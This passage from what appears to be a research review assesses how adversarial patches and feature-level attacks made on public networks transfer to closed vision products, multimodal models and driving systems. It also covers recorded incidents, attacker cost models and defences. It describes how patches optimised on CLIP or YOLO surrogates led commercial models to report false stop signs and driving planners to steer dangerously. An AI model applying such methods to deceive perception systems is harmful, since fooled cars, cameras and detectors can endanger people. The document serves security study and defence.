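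An attacker can also pull the features towards those of a chosen picture *x\**, such as a photo of a stop sign. If the developer froze the backbone, leaving its weights unchanged and training only the head, the product computes exactly the features the attacker planned for. A perfect match with the stop sign's features would make the head output "stop sign", whatever its weights.

Developers often retrain some or all of the backbone too, which people call fine-tuning. The product then contains an altered backbone *f′*. For a picture *x′* that the attacker has modified to resemble *x\**, the triangle inequality gives

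$$\lVert f'(x')-f'(x^*)\rVert \;\le\; \lVert f(x')-f(x^*)\rVert + \lVert f'(x')-f(x')\rVert + \lVert f'(x^*)-f(x^*)\rVert$$

The attacker can use the public network to shrink the first term on the right, but cannot control the other two, which measure how far retraining has moved each picture's features. If a developer borrows only a network's design and trains it from random weights, the public network is just an ordinary surrogate.

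### The early experiments

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018) tested the idea in *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability* on four classifiers they had built from public networks. They added faint noise to a picture so that its features at a chosen layer resembled those of a picture from another class.

| Task | Public network | Layers frozen | Chosen wrong label | Any wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
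| Faces | VGG-Face | 15 of 16 | 92.6% | 100% |
| Irises | VGG16 | 15 of 16 | 95.9% | 100% |
| Traffic signs | VGG16 | 10 of 16 | 43.7% | 95.4% |
| Flowers | ResNet50 | None | 1.1% | 37.3% |

The attack weakened as retraining increased, as expected from the inequality. However, the tasks, the networks and the amount of noise also differed, so retraining may not explain the whole drop. The iris classifier misread almost any noisy picture, so its 100% result is weak evidence about shared features.

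The attack had to target the features. When the 2018 team instead attacked the public network's own labels with a standard white-box method, fewer than 0.3% of the pictures fooled the new classifiers.

The attacker may not need to know in advance which public network a developer used. The team made test pictures that drive all of one candidate network's final features to zero, so a classifier with that frozen backbone gives nearly equal scores to every class. For seven classifiers, the right guess always stood out clearly from the wrong ones. The method failed on the traffic-sign and flower classifiers, where the team had retrained more layers.

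Later attacks needed even less information. The attack in Rezaei and Liu's *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models* requires only the public network. *Headless Horseman* (2020) describes an attack that uses neither the head nor the list of labels and lowered one classifier's accuracy by more than 40%. A Black Hat Asia talk, *The Cost of Learning from the Best*, extended the idea to object detectors.

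Sources disagree somewhat about how much protection full retraining gives. According to *Security of Deep Learning Methodologies* (2019), a survey, the features usually stay close to the public network's even when a developer retrains every layer. That seems to conflict with an attack success rate of 1.1%, but both could be true. Retraining might barely change the features of ordinary photographs, yet change those of a carefully altered picture enough to spoil the imitation.

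Retraining more layers can also lower accuracy, which affects who does it. With only 50 photographs per person, the 2018 team's face classifier was 97.7% accurate when they froze 15 layers but 19.1% accurate when they froze 13. More retraining helped with traffic signs, where freezing all but the last layer gave 62.5% accuracy and freezing ten layers gave 96.2%. A company whose product reads road signs therefore has good reason to retrain heavily, which probably makes the product a poor target for this attack.

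### How many products share a network?

Phone apps provide the best evidence, because researchers can unpack them and compare the networks inside. *Smart at what cost?* (2021) reports 1,666 models in popular Android apps, of which only 318 were distinct. *Automation Slicing and Testing for in-App Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports 3,845 models, 800 of them distinct.

Many of the copies in the 2022 collection came not from public networks but from software kits that SenseTime and Volcengine, ByteDance's cloud business, supply to app developers. This creates a similar weakness, because an attacker who extracts such a network from one app has the weights for every app that uses the same version.

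Two studies compared app models with public ones directly. *Robustness of on-device Models* (Huang, Hu and Chen, 2021) examined 267 models, 182 of which were identical copies from Google's Mobile Vision software. Of the other 85, 61% closely matched the structure of a network in TensorFlow Hub, Google's public library, and about half shared at least 44% of their parameters with one. *Smart App Attack* (Huang and Chen, 2022) found that 280 of 394 apps used only Google's unmodified models. Of the other 114, 53 contained a fine-tuned public network.

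After removing duplicates, *Smart at what cost?* found that only 9% of models shared at least a fifth of their weights with another model in the collection. The 9% probably underestimates reuse. The method would miss a backbone that a developer had retrained end to end, because nearly every weight would have changed slightly, and it would miss a public network that only one app used. Still, the figure suggests that large frozen backbones are less common than the number of copies implies.

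The reuse of public networks helped the attackers in both studies. Huang, Hu and Chen attacked ten apps and succeeded more than three times as often when they knew which public network an app was built on. Even so, only 23% of their altered pictures fooled the apps.

Huang and Chen did better by imitating the developer. They took the same public network, retrained it in the same way on similar pictures, and designed their attack against this copy. The attack worked on 38 of the 53 apps. A traffic-sign app misread 38 of 50 altered stop signs, and a skin-cancer app misread 47 of 50 pictures of melanoma, although its developer had retrained the entire backbone. Full retraining may therefore give little protection against an attacker who can repeat it. But the team had extracted each app's model to identify its origin, so the attack relied on more than public information. Both studies also used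 digital noise, not printed patches.

### What is known about cameras and cars

The clearest evidence for surveillance products comes from a supplier, Ultralytics, which developed several recent versions of YOLO. It reports that Videologic Analytics, a Spanish firm whose clients include large security companies, adopted YOLO models in its products, and that another customer, Camerite, uses YOLO as the core detector in a platform for thousands of cameras. Ultralytics also sells a licence that it requires for closed products that use YOLO, including cameras and products with fine-tuned models.

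These are marketing pages, but they are good evidence that some closed surveillance products contain a well-known open detector. They do not show how common this is or how much the customers retrained the networks. A customer that trains on its own footage may keep the network's design but few of its original features.

It is also unclear how much a shared design helps an attacker. In the reconstructed shop, patches made with a model that shared the target's design worked better than patches made with Faster R-CNN, but the first model had also been trained on the target's outputs. Swearingen's patterns fooled open software associated with Flock but worked much less well on a real Flock camera.

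A direct test would be fairly easy. Researchers could buy a camera whose maker says it runs YOLO, then walk past it carrying, in turn, a patch optimized against the public YOLO weights, a patch optimized against an unrelated detector and a plain print of the same size. If only the YOLO patch worked, the shared backbone would be the likely reason.

Few vendors of cars, drones and large cloud services disclose which backbone they started from, so shared backbones in these systems are mostly an assumption. Inferring a shared network from a successful attack is also risky. For example, the suggestion that Face++ resembles the surrogates in the face-mask study is based on how well the masks worked.

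### Commercial multimodal models

Multimodal models take pictures and text as input and answer in words. Their backbone is an image encoder, which turns the picture into features for a language model. Several open multimodal models reuse an encoder from CLIP, a public family of networks trained to match pictures with captions. Commercial developers mostly keep their encoders secret, but attacks computed on CLIP have worked on their products, which is the strongest current evidence for the threat from feature-level attacks.

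Guo, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *PhysPatch*, tried to make such models report a stop sign in driving scenes that had none. Their surrogates were three CLIP encoders. They minimised

$$L=\sum_{i=1}^{3}\Big[1-\cos\big(g_i(x'),g_i(x^*)\big)\Big]+\eta\sum_{i=1}^{3}\Big[1-\cos\big(u_i(x'),u_i(x^*)\big)\Big]$$

Here *x′* is the scene with the patch and *x\** is a picture of a stop sign. For encoder *i*, *g_i* gives the features of the whole picture, and *u_i* gives a compressed summary of the features of its parts. The cosine is 1 when two sets of features point in the same direction. *η* sets the balance between the two sums. The formula does not depend on the commercial model.

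The patch covered about 1% of the picture and could change each pixel value by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, so it was hard to see. The team prompted each model to describe the object most likely to influence the car's next decision. GPT-4o then rated how closely the answer matched the target, and a score above 0.5 counted as a success. The digital tests used 992 scenes and the printed tests used ten. The team also ran DAPatch, an earlier patch method, with the same surrogates and limits.

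| Model | DAPatch, digital | PhysPatch, digital | PhysPatch, printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.9% | 40.3% | 2 of 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.3% | 26.1% | Not reported |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.4% | 25.4% | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.6% | 14.5% | 1 of 10 |
| Llama 3.2 90B (open) | 2.4% | 37.2% | 3 of 10 |

The attack transferred substantially to closed commercial models. No model reported a stop sign in the unaltered scenes, and the low DAPatch figures make it unlikely that just any small disturbance would have led them to report one. In a separate test, GPT-4o chose an action because of the false sign in 37.4% of scenes.

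The patches are not universal, because each is made for one scene. The algorithm uses GPT-4o to choose a suitable place in a photograph and starts from the pixels already there. For the printed version, Guo and colleagues varied the angle and brightness during optimisation, but still made each patch for a particular scene. Two successes in ten scenes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

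A universal patch, which has to work in every scene, would probably do worse under the same limits on size and visibility, but an attacker would not have to keep to those limits. In tests on 100 scenes, enlarging the patch from 120 to 150 pixels across raised the success rate on GPT-4o from 36% to 42%, and allowing larger pixel changes also helped. It is therefore hard to guess how well a large, conspicuous universal patch would work.

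It is also unclear whether shared weights explain the transfer. LLaVA, an open model that does use a CLIP encoder, reported the false sign in 38.4% of scenes, slightly less often than GPT-4o. GPT-4o may have been at a disadvantage, since the team used it to help place the patches and used its drawing tool to make the target picture. Guo and colleagues also note that their patches partly resemble the target object. The models may have recognised a faint stop sign, much as the drones may have followed a picture of a person. Networks that share no weights could make the same mistake if they had all learned what a stop sign looks like.

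Guo and colleagues tested general-purpose models from 2024 and 2025 on photographs rather than in cars, and left out models built specifically for driving. The rates may not hold for newer models.

### Language models that drive

*Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on three open driving models, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, using patches on a bus shelter and a roadside billboard in a simulator. One patch was meant to make the model accelerate towards a pedestrian, and the other to make it turn towards a concrete barrier. The models recommended the dangerous action in 73.5% to 76.0% of frames, compared with 3.8% to 6.3% without the attack.

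These high rates are not evidence of a shared-backbone attack. Although Dolphins uses a CLIP image encoder, Fernandez and colleagues searched for patches by querying driving models and did not use the encoder's gradients. They estimate that each patch takes about 6,000 queries. The total would be 30,000 if each of the five randomly varied copies of a candidate needed its own query. An attacker could make that many queries to a model they run themselves, but not to one they can reach only through a car's dashboard.

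Each patch also had a fixed place in one type of scene, and the random variations were small, with shifts of up to five pixels and brightness changes of up to 10%. The search optimized the patches to work throughout an approach, but not on other streets.

### When only the backbone is shared

*Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of what a shared backbone adds in driving. It covers four open planners, which are networks that turn camera images into a path for the car. Three, from the GTRS family, use the same backbone design and preprocess images the same way. The fourth, DiffusionDrive, uses a different backbone and a lower resolution.

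For each planner, the team computed one noise pattern to add to every frame, then tested it on the other planners. The planners' driving scores run from 0 to 1. Noise made for GTRS-DP cut that planner's score from 0.87 to 0.09, but cut GTRS-Dense's only from 0.86 to 0.78. Noise made for GTRS-Dense cut that planner's score from 0.86 to 0.57 and GTRS-DP's from 0.87 to 0.81. The transferred noise therefore did about 30% as much damage to GTRS-Dense as noise made for it, and about 9% as much to GTRS-DP. Almost none of the effect transferred between DiffusionDrive and the GTRS planners.

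A shared backbone clearly helped, but it closed only a small part of the gap. The noise might have transferred better if the team had aimed it at the backbone's features instead of the final path. But when Bouzidi and colleagues pushed the features as far as possible from their normal values, GTRS scores fell by 19% to 23%, compared with 40% to 80% for noise aimed at the path, and DiffusionDrive's score did not fall at all. Features can change a lot without affecting a head that doesn't use them. This may be why pulling the features towards a particular object, as in the 2018 attack and *PhysPatch*, has worked better.

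The team also made universal patches and pasted them onto nearby vehicles. With full access to the model, the patches raised DiffusionDrive's collision rate from 1.3% to 13.6%, while a random texture raised it to 2.2%. The team made a separate patch for each recorded drive and tested it on scenes from that drive. The team tested transfer only with full-frame noise, so the results don't show how well the patches would transfer.

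Tests on closed products show little sign of shared backbones. Mao and colleagues found no surrogate architecture that transferred best across the cloud services. If a service were a lightly modified copy of a public network, one surrogate might have stood out. In the car tests, patches made with YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, two of the most popular open detectors, mostly failed. Two patches worked, both on the same car, but they came from different detectors. If that car had shared a backbone with one of the detectors, both successful patches would probably have come from that detector.

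This counter-evidence is also limited. At least one of the three car attacks, FTE, targeted the surrogate's final scores instead of its features, and the 2018 experiments suggest that such attacks can miss a weakness in a shared backbone. An attacker who owns the product can also test patches from several popular backbones without knowing which one it uses. When more developers reuse the same networks, the attacker has fewer patches to print.

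## Have patches been used in real attacks, and would attackers choose them?

Every patch described so far came from researchers, hobbyists or clothing companies. The risk to closed products also depends on whether attackers would want to use patches, and the methods they have already used against vision systems are some guide to that.

### Recorded attacks on vision systems

ATLAS is a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, run by the American non-profit research organisation MITRE (2026). Its July 2026 release contains 68 case studies, which MITRE divides into 18 incidents and 50 exercises. Only four of the incidents involved deceiving a vision system, and none used an optimised patch. The table lists these four incidents first, followed by four exercises on vision systems.

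| Target | Kind | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai tax office's face recognition | Attack | Hijacked camera feed | Two people collected $77 million through a fake company |
| ID.me, an identity-checking service, in California | Attack | Wigs and forged driving licences | One person received at least $3.4 million in unemployment benefits |
| Commercial detector of phishing pages | Attack | Hand-altered company logos | Fooled the logo check, but other checks caught the pages |
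| Identity checks at financial services | Tool on sale to criminals | Fake documents and deepfake selfie videos | No losses listed |
| Commercial face identification service | Red-team exercise | Printed, optimised patch | The intended misidentifications |
| New Microsoft product | Red-team exercise | Unnoticeable changes to an image | Misclassification |
| Face login on mobile devices | Red-team exercise | Live face-swapped video | Passed the check |
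| Android apps | Research demonstration | Backdoor inserted into the app's model | 54 vulnerable apps |

MITRE's own red team, which attacks systems with permission, made the only printed patch. In 2020, the team used a valid account on a commercial face identification service and queried the service to find out which people it could identify. The team then built a proxy model from open data, optimised a patch on that model using expectation over transformation, and printed it. The patch caused the misidentifications the team wanted. This is another case of a patch transferring successfully to a closed product, but MITRE gives no success rate, so the patch's reliability is unclear.

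MITRE also rates the evidence for each technique. Its *Updates* (2025) define "demonstrated" as effective in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" as used by an attacker in a real incident. MITRE rates physical countermeasures, which include adversarial prints, as "demonstrated". This rating is only a rough guide to patches, because the category also includes disguises, and the man who defeated ID.me's checks arguably wore one.

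### What missing reports can tell us

ATLAS is far from complete. None of its case studies involves a car, a drone or a surveillance camera, and it omits even well-known demonstrations such as the strip of tape that made a Tesla misread a speed limit. It also has no cases from protests or battlefields, so we can't tell from it whether protesters or soldiers have tried patches. People do buy adversarial clothing, and some presumably wear it past real cameras, but sales don't show whether the cameras failed to detect them.

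Even a much better catalogue would miss many attacks. Someone has to notice that a system failed, work out that a pattern caused the failure, and report it. If each attack has an independent chance *r* of reaching the record, the chance that *N* attacks all go unrecorded is

$$P(\text{no record}) = (1-r)^N$$

A thorough search that found no attacks would be fair evidence that patches have not caused many crashes, but weak evidence that few people have used them to hide from cameras. Suppose investigators would identify the cause of half the crashes caused by patches. The chance that five such crashes would all go unrecorded is then about 3%. But if only one in a hundred people who hide from a camera with a patch is found out, the chance that 100 successful evasions would leave no record is about 37%.

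The phishing case illustrates how attacks come to light. Investigators found the altered logos in the detector's logs, and other parts of the system had flagged the pages. They might never have noticed a page that fooled every part.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

The best-known argument that attackers would not bother with patches comes from Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. They argue that attackers defeat machine-learning systems with simple tactics, and that security staff therefore give little priority to defences against adversarial attacks. They support this with three case studies. One examines evasive phishing pages, 100 of which they have published as screenshots, and another draws on a 2021 contest in evading phishing detectors.

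According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), Apruzzese and colleagues could not identify any real attacker who computed gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about attacks on computer networks, but cites earlier work and reports no new search.

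*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* compares six widely studied kinds of attack with a survey of 271 people who work with AI in industry. All six were relevant to some real systems, but studies of them often assumed that attackers had information they would rarely have in practice. White-box attacks on closed products are an obvious example.

However, this evidence only partly applies to patches. Much of it concerns phishing and network intrusion, where an attacker whose first trick fails can often try another within seconds. An attacker who walks up to a camera may get only one attempt, so they have more reason to prepare carefully.

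Attackers can also optimise patterns without gradients, as in the query-based searches. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) raises the same possibility for attacks on malware detectors. So even if no real attacker computes gradients, some may still use optimised patterns.

### When an ordinary sign is enough

In 2021, Nassi, Nassi and colleagues asked whether fooling driver assistance requires a complicated attack (*Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera Using a Projector*). They tested the Mobileye 630 PRO, an add-on camera and display that warns the driver but does not control the car.

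The team projected pictures of speed limit signs onto a screen and drove a Renault Captur towards them at about 25 km/h. The unit accepted signs in every colour they tried, including black and white, but rejected all seven wrong shapes, such as a triangle and a star. A sign had to be at least 16 centimetres across, and a tenth of a second was long enough for the unit to read it. The attack worked at all hours, though best in the evening and at night.

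They then mounted the projector on a drone and projected a 90 km/h sign onto a building on a street with a 30 km/h limit. The unit displayed 90. They report no success rate for this test, but together with the screen tests it is good evidence that an attacker can make this product report a false sign without an adversarial pattern.

The unit misread signs with unreal speed limits less often than Nassi and colleagues suggest. They conclude that it reads such signs as similar real ones. It did read 88 as 80 and 190 as 110, for example, but it displayed nothing for 15 of the 21 numbers they tried.

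A printed sign on a pole would be simpler and cheaper than a drone with a projector, but the drone lets the attacker stay away from the road and leave nothing behind. A printed patch has neither advantage, so an attacker who only wants a car to display a false speed limit has little reason to use one.

### What a patch offers that a mask does not

Attackers can also carry out most hiding attacks with simple methods, such as putting a bag over a stop sign, wearing a mask or spraying paint on a camera lens. None of these depends much on which model the product uses, so weak transfer between models is not a problem.

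Attackers also have cheap alternatives to patches for fooling face recognition. *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks* (2024) describes attacking black-box systems with printed photographs of faces under specially chosen lighting. The paper suggests that people in industry may care less than academics do about whether an attack is hard to see.

An attacker's main reason to prefer a patch is that people may not realise what it is for. Drivers will notice a missing stop sign, and a guard may stop someone in a mask, but a patterned shirt can pass for fashion and a marked sign for vandalism, so the attacker can plausibly deny bad intent. A patch can also be reused, and one expert can design it for thousands of people who know nothing about neural networks.

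Apruzzese and colleagues want researchers to take attackers' costs into account. A simple way to do so is to write the value of an attack to one user as

$$U = pG - (1-p)L - c - \frac{F}{N}$$

Here *p* is the chance that the attack works, *G* is the user's gain if it does, and *L* is the loss if it fails. *c* is the cost of making one copy, and *F* is the cost of designing the patch, which *N* users share. If the design costs $20,000, splitting it among 10,000 users reduces each user's share to $2. A mask has almost no design cost, so sharing the patch's design cost removes much of the mask's price advantage.

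Sharing a design works less well if it has to fit each user or is hard to make. Most of the face patches tested on commercial products were made for one person. Borsukiewicz et al. (2026) note that adversarial clothes and glasses can be hard for users to reproduce, and propose a pattern that people paint on their faces instead. Vendors can also download a shared file and train their models to resist it. A secret patch may therefore keep working for longer, but fewer people can use it.

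### Who would gain?

**Evading a camera.** The formula helps explain why two people might judge the same patch very differently. If we ignore the costs of design and printing, an attack is worth trying when *p* exceeds *L*/(*G* + *L*). A burglar who would lose nine times as much if caught as they would gain if they succeeded needs a patch that works more than 90% of the time. Even if the patch works, the camera may still record their face, so they would also want a mask.

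People who want privacy are probably the most likely users of universal patches, and weak transfer should deter them least. Someone who objects to routine tracking would walk or drive past the camera anyway, so a failed patch leaves them little worse off. Even a patch that works one time in five could be worthwhile if wearing it is legal and doesn't attract attention. Drivers risk more where altering a licence plate is a crime.

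**Causing a crash.** Nassi and colleagues consider two possible aims, harming a particular driver and causing chaos among many cars. A patch is poorly suited to harming a particular driver, because the attacker would have to know the victim's car, make the patch work on a single approach, and hope that the driver doesn't intervene. Removing a sign or putting an obstacle in the road is easier and affects almost any car.

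A patch makes more sense for an attacker who can wait, because even an unreliable one can cause errors over time. If 10,000 cars passed a patch each day, 1% of them were a vulnerable model, and the patch fooled 5% of those, it would cause about five errors a day. Most would probably lead to nothing worse than a wrong number on a display. Repeated errors in one place would also give investigators a good clue.

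Deniability matters most to someone who wants the car to be blamed, such as a fraudster seeking compensation from its manufacturer. A missing sign or an obstacle would suggest sabotage, while a few marks on the road might not. This motive is plausible, but no incident in ATLAS involves anything like it.

**Disabling a drone.** The umbrella that lured consumer drones within reach has a clearer practical use. It looks harmless, and its owner can test it on a shop-bought drone. Simpler defences, such as going indoors, protect the person but do not stop the drone's surveillance.

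However, the umbrella helps only against a drone that is following its holder automatically. A human pilot could notice that the drone was getting too close and take over. An ordinary photograph of a person might work as well as the optimised pattern.

Armed forces have more money and may be able to test patches on captured drones, but their targets may use sensors besides an ordinary camera. RAND, an American research organisation, argues that the US military should judge adversarial attacks by whether they are feasible in operations and what effects they could have. It adds that combining different kinds of sensor can reduce the risk.

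### How long a patch stays useful

A patch takes more work per use if the target soon changes. Cloud providers can replace a model for every customer at once, without telling anyone. Patches made for one version of openpilot often still worked on others, so an update may weaken a patch without making it useless. The attacker may not know which version the victim has, and would have to keep retesting the patch.

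Products that people install and forget are easier targets. Suppose a manufacturer fixes a weakness only in new units, sales are steady and each unit lasts *T* years. After *t* years, the share of units in use that are still vulnerable is

$$1-\frac{t}{T}$$

If cars last 15 years, two thirds of those on the road would still have the weakness five years after the fix. McAfee's tape, for example, could have kept working against older Teslas long after Mobileye had improved its camera.

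Vendors also have to accept that there is something to fix. Tencent Keen Security Lab's 2019 report on Tesla covered both a software flaw and physical deception. According to FreightWaves' *Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road*, Tesla had already fixed the flaw that allowed remote control of the steering, with updates in 2017 and 2018, but it again dismissed the road stickers as unrealistic. The company paid up to $15,000 for bug reports, but this one did not qualify.

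Enrique Dans, a professor at IE Business School, defended Tesla's position in the same article, comparing the stickers to a booby trap. The comparison is partly fair, since no manufacturer can prepare for every way of tampering with a road. But unlike a booby trap, which would endanger any driver, these stickers mainly mislead a car that steers itself, so the manufacturer is in the best position to reduce the danger.

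Nassi, Ben-Netanel and colleagues report in *MobilBye* (2019), an earlier version of the projector study, that they had sent their findings to Mobileye and Tesla and were waiting for replies. They also propose that each road sign carry a QR code with its type, its location and a digital signature, which the car would check before accepting the sign. This defence would not depend on recognising any particular attack.

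A false sign would then fail however convincing it looked, unless the attacker copied a genuine code and falsified the car's satellite position. But cars would still have to accept signs without codes until authorities had replaced every sign. The codes also wouldn't help a car that failed to notice a real sign.
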